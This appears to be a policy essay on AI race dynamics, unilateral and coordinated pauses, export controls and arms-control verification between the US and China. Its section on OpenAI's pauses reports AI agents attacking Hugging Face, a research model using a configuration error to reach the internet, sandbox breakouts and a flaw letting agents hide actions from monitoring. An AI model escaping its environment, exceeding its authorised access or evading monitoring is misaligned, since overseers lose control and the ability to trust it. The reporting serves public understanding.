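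In September 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that America was ahead by at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and that some people said two. He also opposed opening up American AI to China, on the grounds that a country in the lead has no reason to share.

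Trump uses only half of Aschenbrenner's argument. If the United States really is a year ahead, its lead would let it pause for several months and still finish first. Trump could reply that nobody knows the exact size of the lead, as his own range of one to two years suggests. But a government that will never give up any of its lead for safety can't justify the lead on safety grounds.

China says it wants to develop AI quickly and supports international rules for it. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. The Foreign Ministry's one-page account of the September summit included promises of a channel for reporting AI incidents and a November discussion of risks and benefits but, as CBS News describes it,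 no offer to slow down. Chinese officials have shown more interest in joint rules than Trump has, but they haven't said China would stop if the United States did.

### The earlier example with a rival

The earlier illustration can show how a rival changes the choice. It used invented values of 100 for the world as it is, 125 if AI succeeds and 0 after a catastrophe. Without a rival, the highest acceptable risk was 20%.

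Now suppose there are two countries, and each one's project carries an independent risk p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. If both projects succeed, each country gets 125. If only one country proceeds and succeeds, the other falls behind and gets 80.

The tables below give the average value to one country, and the other country faces the same choice. Comparing the two numbers in a column shows which option is better for the first country, given what its rival chooses.

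| Risk of 10% | Rival abstains | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 100 | 72 |
| **Proceed** | 112.5 | 101.3 |

At a 10% risk, proceeding is better in both columns. When both countries proceed, each gets slightly more than 100, so neither has a reason to want a treaty.

| Risk of 15% | Rival abstains | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 100 | 68 |
| **Proceed** | 106.3 | 90.3 |

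At 15%, each country still does better by proceeding, whatever its rival does. But if both proceed, each gets 90.3, whereas each would get 100 if both abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A simple promise to abstain is unreliable because each side would gain by breaking it.

| Risk of 30% | Rival abstains | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 100 | 56 |
| **Proceed** | 87.5 | 61.3 |

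At 30%, a country should abstain if it expects its rival to abstain and proceed if it expects its rival to proceed. If the rival abstains, cheating would leave the country worse off. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The obstacle to mutual restraint is now each country's fear that the other will proceed, rather than the temptation to cheat.

| Risk of 50% | Rival abstains | Rival proceeds |
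|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 100 | 40 |
| **Proceed** | 62.5 | 31.3 |

At 50%, abstaining is better even if the rival goes ahead, because a second project would mostly raise the chance that everyone gets 0.

The boundaries between these games come from three comparisons:

- Both countries gain from proceeding together if 125 × (1 − p)² is more than 100, so p must be below about 10.6%.
- Proceeding is better against a rival that abstains if 125 × (1 − p) is more than 100, so p must be below 20%.
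- Proceeding is better against a rival that proceeds if 125 × (1 − p)² is more than 80 × (1 − p), so p must be below 36%.

People who disagree about the risk therefore also disagree about which game the two countries are playing, even if they agree about everything else, including how much to distrust the Chinese government. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will see a treaty as a pointless sacrifice. Someone who puts it at 15% will worry mainly that China would cheat, while someone who puts it at 30% will worry mainly that each side might wrongly expect the other to cheat. Someone who puts it at 50% will think the United States should stop even if China continues.

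The two governments can also disagree about the risk, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race. Suppose one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 30%. The first will proceed whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will also proceed, because it values proceeding at 61.3 and holding back alone at 56, although it believes joint restraint would have been worth 100.

Within the trust dilemma, the amount of trust a country needs depends heavily on the risk. With a risk of 30%, abstaining is the better choice if the rival is at least about 30% likely to abstain too, but with a risk of 21%, the rival must be over 90% likely to abstain. Evidence that AI is more dangerous would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if the two governments trusted each other no more than before.

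Aschenbrenner's claim about dominance concerns the payoff of 80 for falling behind. If that payoff were 20, a country should join a race at any risk up to 84%, and if falling behind were as bad as extinction, it should join at any risk. But the 20% boundary would not change, because a country whose rival abstains won't fall behind. Two governments that both put the risk at 30% would still prefer joint restraint, however terrible it would be to lose. So the prospect of decisive power makes a race unavoidable only if the risk is also fairly low or the rival can't be trusted to abstain.

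Treating the two risks as independent is a simplification. American and Chinese developers use similar methods, so both projects might fail for the same reason. If they always failed together, a country that joined its rival's race would add no danger and should join at any level of risk. The 36% boundary would disappear, and any risk above 20% would create a trust dilemma.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a more elaborate version of this choice. It fixes the risk from racing at 15% and varies how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. One country can be ahead of the other, and neither is sure how much capability superintelligence requires. In the model, a race is most likely when the countries are nearly level. Pausing is rational over a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller or the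 countries are less certain that they could win a race. The leader may also pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races to overtake it, which cannot happen in a symmetrical example like the one above.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in both countries' interests, and that it is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what Trump and Xi believe. In their model, a country that pauses can still win, so a leader loses less by pausing than by giving up the technology. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban.

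### How careful the competitors would be

Developers can choose how careful to be, as well as whether to proceed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

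A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is very small, almost any team can win by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε, so the cost is ε/n. Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals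 the cost, which happens when

s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n (enmity times the number of teams), the teams take every precaution. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, safety is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Their formulas for the other cases give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, which means the most capable team can beat the least capable one even if only the more capable team takes precautions.

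| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger of a race, and extra teams usually increase it. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety, since it would rarely win otherwise. When every team also knows its rivals' capabilities, the smaller the gap between the leader and the runner-up, the fewer precautions the leader can take without risking its lead.

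Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to be reckless. The result about knowledge also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. If a small lead only improves the odds of winning, countries that discover a large gap between them may compete less, so openness can be safer than each country knowing only its own strength.

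This matters because arms control depends on information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their progress secret when enmity is high, but admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. AI companies publish their test scores anyway, so the case of full knowledge is probably closest to reality.

The model doesn't cover abandonment, since every team has to compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives two countries the option of waiting. Each may learn more about the technology over time, and a country that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use it without any danger. Before then, it can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or gamble on the most powerful version it can build. A country gets 0 for winning and −e for losing, and both countries get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is less than 1, losing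 is always better than a disaster.

They find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, both countries avoid the most powerful version when each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, but use it at every stage of the race when the risk is below about 17%. If engineers reduced the risk from 21% to 16%, the countries would start using the version they had avoided, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further safety improvements would eventually lower it again.

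The result complicates the popular proposal that countries share what they learn about making AI safe. If fear of an accident is part of what holds a government back, a modest improvement in safety might remove the fear without removing enough of the danger. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Agreement seems easy because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI.

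The other main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a capable country that dreads losing may gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it catches up. A close race is still the most dangerous kind, as it is in the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the countries are only moderately hostile or if the one behind is too weak to win even by taking risks. Holding China back could therefore be safe if it leaves China hopelessly far behind, but dangerous if it leaves China within reach of the lead. We can't tell which of these a gap of one or two years would be, because the levels of knowledge in the paper's model don't correspond to any length of time.

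A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, suggests that a leading country could persuade a rival to give up one dangerous kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in exchange. Under some conditions, neither side would want to break this bargain. Trump's refusal to open up American AI would rule out such a bargain.

No AI race has been completed, so these models can't be tested against one. They help identify which assumptions matter, and enmity matters in all of them. Competitors in these models may risk a disaster to avoid losing, but Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. both leave out enmity so strong that a government would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Rendall et al. quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red".

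### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace rejected the comparison to an arms race in a 2023 Time article, "AI Is Not an Arms Race". In a classic arms race, each side gains by arming, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither armed. An AI race is different because the winner may also be destroyed. She compares the competitors to people standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They might all get across by walking carefully, but if one sprints to get there first, the ice may break under everyone.

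Whether to race then depends on how much safety a slower pace provides, how bad it is to come second and how the others will react. Competitors can also talk to each other and make commitments, which the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Grace thinks the countries may be in one of the last two games in the tables above rather than the second.

Her argument won't persuade someone who puts the risk at 10%, and it isn't meant to show that the risk is higher. A harder problem is that a runner may believe he is more careful than the person next to him, which is similar to Amodei's case against stopping. That belief can be a good reason to run if the others are certain to run anyway. But even a careful runner adds weight to the ice, so his care doesn't help if the others are running only because he is.

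Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead accept Aschenbrenner's assumptions. They argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if it improved that country's forces so suddenly that rivals had no time to catch up, and if it also defeated nuclear deterrence. They then ask what a race would be like if all this were true.

Under the same assumptions, racing would be extremely dangerous, and the danger would grow with the size of the advantage at stake. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. A system that improved so suddenly would also be especially hard to control, and if it could defeat a superpower's army, it could threaten the country that built it. Even if the system obeyed its owners, they would gain as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and an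 American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed governments face a trust dilemma and would race only if they expected others to.

An advocate of racing can avoid this conclusion by making a weaker claim. AI could be worth having first even if it only made a country richer and its army somewhat better, and an advantage of that size would give rivals less reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without trying to build superintelligence. That is possible in principle, but the American companies that provide much of the lead are also trying to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, while Vaynman and Volpe predict the opposite. The partnerships between defence contractors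 and AI companies support Vaynman and Volpe's prediction.

It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no sign of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they don't think Chinese leaders publicly talk or act as if they were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that almost all of the talk of such a race came from people linked to the United States. Some of the lobbying that promotes this view comes from technology companies, which benefit when politicians accept it. The American government has also been inconsistent, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

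This evidence has some value, but a secret programme would also leave few public signs, and Alibaba's plans show that at least one large Chinese company has the ambition. Even if there is no race today, China might not stay behind if the United States stopped. Rendall and colleagues make the more useful point that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

### The danger of war

Governments that fear a rival's growing power have sometimes attacked before the rival became too strong. Katzke and Futerman think that China or Russia might try to stop an American superintelligence project with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war would not escalate. They think the United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not realise what superintelligence could do, did not find out about the project, or expected to win the race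 themselves. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments understand what they are racing for, the second is unlikely because the project would be so large, and the third would require a close race that the United States might lose.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even with superintelligence, a country would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Other analysts expect espionage to keep any advantage from lasting.

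They worry about what could happen later. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from changing the balance of power. A government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips, a race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over China's claim to the island. Even a mistaken fear of losing their nuclear deterrent could make leaders act hastily in a crisis.

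Doubts that leaders would start a preventive war apply mainly to the present. They have little reason to attack while superintelligence is hypothetical, but they would have more if a project were visibly close to success. An American lead might therefore look safest early on and become most dangerous just before the United States could use it.

### Promising not to use the advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could keep its lead and still convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest define restraint as a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Unlike abandonment, it would still allow the country to build the technology. They doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, but point out that a rival's fear of one can cause a war even if the fear is mistaken.

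Such a promise is hard to believe. Countries usually show they are serious by risking something they would lose if they broke their word, such as their reputation. But a country that could dominate the world might no longer care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. New leaders may also take over, or power may change the current ones.

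Spending money in advance doesn't help either. A rival learns nothing from the payment, because a peaceful government would gladly pay to avoid a war and so would an aggressive one waiting for its advantage to arrive.

A better signal would make a government lose more if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth much less than world domination, and a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might take them back by force. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and AI systems that reliably refuse to help conquer anyone. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse so reliably, or how to prove to a suspicious rival that no AI without this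 safeguard exists.

Weaker measures may still be useful, because the United States doesn't have to remove every doubt. To fear disaster, Chinese leaders would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that it would use it against them. If they gave each of these a 50% probability, given the ones before it, they would see a one in eight chance of disaster. Lowering only the third probability to 20% would reduce that chance to one in twenty. These numbers are invented, but they show why modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train AI systems to follow, and giving Congress more control over secret weapons and first strikes.

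American leaders have mostly sent the opposite message. The Trump administration has declared that it wants global dominance in AI. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read such statements would have good reason to doubt a later promise of restraint.

A promise could make a preventive war less likely if China fully believed it, but even then, China and the United States would each be exposed to an accident in the other's laboratories.

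## What happens when one company or country holds back alone

The usual objection to holding back alone is that the work will continue elsewhere. Hughes wanted international rules partly because a country that restricts research by itself may only send it abroad. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to companies or countries outside the restriction. If an AI company cancels a training run that needed 100,000 chips and its competitors rent 70,000 of them, leakage is 70%.

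If competitors take up only part of the work a company cancels, the total amount of work falls, but the danger may not. Suppose a cancelled training run carried a 1% risk of disaster. If competitors are equally careful, moving 70% of the work to them lowers the risk to about 0.7%. If their carelessness doubles the risk of the same work, the risk rises to about 1.4%. A company's case for carrying on therefore depends on its being more careful than its competitors.

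### How long a lead lasts

Rivals can also catch up while the leader stands still. If the leader is L months ahead and halts for H months, its remaining lead is

L − r × H

where r is the rival's speed during the halt as a share of its normal speed. The next table uses a four-month lead and a six-month halt.

| Rival's speed during the halt | Rival's progress | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
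| 125% | 7.5 months | 3.5 months behind |
| 100% | 6 months | 2 months behind |
| 67% | 4 months | Level |
| 50% | 3 months | 1 month ahead |

If the leader halts alone, a rival might speed up because it attracts the leader's customers, staff and chips, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. But a rival four months behind can keep copying what the leader has already released. It might continue at full speed for four months, catch up, and only then slow to half speed, leaving the leader one month behind when the halt ends. To stay ahead, the leader would also have to keep its newest work out of the rival's reach.

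One way to copy a model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is true, Chinese developers rely on American models to some extent, but that doesn't show how fast they would progress without them, so the half-speed figure is a guess.

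Leads in AI are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Trump's estimate of the American lead, one to two years, is longer than either.

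Epoch's figure is based on released models, so it leaves out unreleased ones. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, which is easier to argue if leads are short, and Trump was claiming to be winning.

By Amodei's figures, an American company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind its American competitors but not behind China. If all the American companies stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the United States would end up level with China or up to six months ahead. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a long national halt than against a short pause by one company.

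Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A 12-month lead would last one year against a rival moving at full speed and two years against a rival moving at half speed. The United States might therefore barely manage the slowdown Amodei wants without China's help, but not the one Lifland wants.

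Lifland still recommends that the United States pause first. He wants it to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, even a halt too short to make AI safe can be useful, because its main purpose is to start negotiations.

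### Slowing the rival instead

The United States has mostly tried to hold China back rather than itself. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the formula, this is meant to lower r. Amodei wants to keep these restrictions while seeking safety talks with China, and supports stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

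There is fairly good evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips, but Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export official, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

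But advanced chips still reach China despite the controls. Nvidia responded to the first version by designing a chip for China, the H800, that fell just within the limits, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model that made it famous. Washington tightened the limits to cover the H800 a year after the first version. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

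The main argument against the controls is that they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which then have more money to improve their chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the policy a failure in 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50%. He was not a neutral observer, since he wanted to sell more chips there. China had set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls. It would have pursued self-reliance without them, though probably with less support from its own AI companies.

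The controls probably slow China's AI development now but help its chipmakers advance faster later. That tradeoff makes sense for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, but less sense for someone who expects it in twenty.

Controls extend how long the United States could pause without falling behind, but they may make a joint pause harder to arrange. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers" and exclude the country from global governance. A Chinese official could reasonably question whether to agree to a pause with a country that is already trying to slow China's progress.

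### The letter of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked every laboratory to stop together for six months, not for one company to hold back alone. Elon Musk, its best-known signatory, had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, but said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, OpenAI was doing part of what the letter asked, for its own reasons.

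The proposed six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back most. Only OpenAI was known to have a model as strong as GPT-4, so Google, Anthropic and the others could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the rule. This made the pause easier for them to accept than for OpenAI, but they refused too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic set out levels of capability in its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with the safeguards it would need to have in place at each level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed itself to pausing development if the safeguards were not ready. This commitment did not depend on a joint halt, but from 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same level without them.

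Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued in its new policy document, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

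Both reasons existed in 2023. Anthropic had competitors then, and a promise to pause is worth making only because keeping it may go against the company's interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The best defence of Anthropic is that it had hoped its example would lead other companies or governments to adopt similar limits with real force, and had learned that mostly they did not.

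Anthropic now commits to delaying only when it has a significant lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so that condition may seldom hold. The rules on competitors are in an appendix, which Anthropic kept in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It then suspended some training for two weeks, mainly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). It restarted the large runs ten days later. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and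 delays to frontier research", but it launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

The next pause was wider and shorter. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and cut off internet access.

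OpenAI used the pause to overhaul its security, but outsiders have only partly confirmed the result. Earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

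No competitor stopped training to match OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI said it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing what standards its rivals were following.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. In late September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The training of other models resumed within days of that report. Shelving a release keeps a model from the public, but the developer can still use the model, or what it learned from building it, to make the next one.

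### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic has held back both products and training. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also suspended cyber evaluations run by outsiders and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

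On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's longest known training delay. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its makers' intentions). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to begin. The company had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, listing it as a risk to investors in its stock market flotation documents. This makes the delay more likely to be real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. But Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, during the delay, so customers lost little.

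Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because pretraining is one step in a longer process, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay. The 14-day wait before using new models for research on better ones would matter more. If Anthropic kept up that practice, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide ranges. They also don't measure whether the six-week delay helps secure the model weights, and it may be useful if that was the aim.

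Lifland's estimate also bears on how much ground a company loses by delaying. If a delay slows progress by only a few days, rivals gain only a few days. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it may be substantial for the release date of one model. But six weeks is a very weak test of what happens to a company that gives up its lead, and so are OpenAI's pauses of 11 days and two weeks, because none of these was long enough for a competitor to erase a lead of several months. The delay to Mythos was long enough, but it delayed sales, and Anthropic could keep developing in the meantime.

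### Calls to slow down together

While making these short pauses, companies and their employees also asked for ways to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading developers work out a coordinated way to pause if the risks grew, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). In July employees of the frontier companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The 1,224 signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to change pace yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many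 of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

The pressure they described comes partly from investors. About 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

By early September, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published a three-step plan the next day. In the first step, which Anthropic took alone, companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries adopt common standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is coordination with governments such as China's. Amodei noted that the law makes some agreements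 between companies difficult, since competitors that jointly restrict output may break antitrust rules.

Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too, but added that pacing does not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg did not think the whole industry needed to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In effect, he was defending each company's right to decide alone. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

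Competitors copied Anthropic's least demanding step, but no company copied a pause in training. Amodei calls such copying a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice shames or tempts others into following, and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a fair example. But by December, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect.

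### Pledges that depend on others

Most of these statements amount to "we will if others do". A believable conditional pledge can help if the companies or countries face a trust dilemma, because it reduces the doubt that keeps them from stopping. It achieves much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because the temptation to cheat remains.

The wording of a conditional pledge determines whether anyone will ever have to act on it. Tech Trenches described Anthropic's June proposal as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism of a pledge that requires every developer in the world to join. Governments avoided this problem in the Montreal Protocol by agreeing that it would take effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. No single country could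 block the treaty, and each country knew when its obligations would begin.

AI companies could write something similar. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and tell the others, who would then pause related work until they had suitable safeguards. Such a scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or the law. Events in July 2026 came close to testing the public-pressure version. OpenAI's models had done something plainly dangerous, the incident became widely known within days, and OpenAI stopped part of its work. The other companies had not agreed beforehand to stop too, and they kept training frontier models.

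A company that promises to pause if others do must also mean it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei opposes pausing because of AI's benefits, his confidence about safety and his fear of authoritarian states, and only the last of these reasons would disappear if everyone stopped. If the other two are enough for him, an agreement with China would not lead him to support a pause. He has also promised to stop if he loses his confidence about safety, whatever rivals do. But Anthropic would judge whether that had happened, and it gave up its earlier promise when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company.

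So far, no AI company is known to have stopped because another had. Every known pause came from a company's worries about its own systems rather than from a pledge made in advance. Conditional pledges have not had a proper test, because nobody has yet made one that names the participants, the activity they would stop and the event that would trigger the halt. American companies could make such a pledge without waiting for China, because their nearest competitors are other American companies. Congress could write the same terms into law for all of them, but not for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

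## Whether rivals can agree and check each other

Only an agreement between governments could hold OpenAI and DeepSeek to the same rule. Each government would want proof that the other was keeping its promises. But inspections that provide this proof can also reveal military secrets, which often prevents an agreement.

### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman mainly blame monitoring. A country will limit its weapons only if it can see enough of its rival's forces to be sure that the rival is doing the same. But that access may also reveal where the rival is weak and how to defeat it. The two can agree only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

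One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to search military and security sites to find out whether Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and he feared that the inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. He had some reason to worry. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

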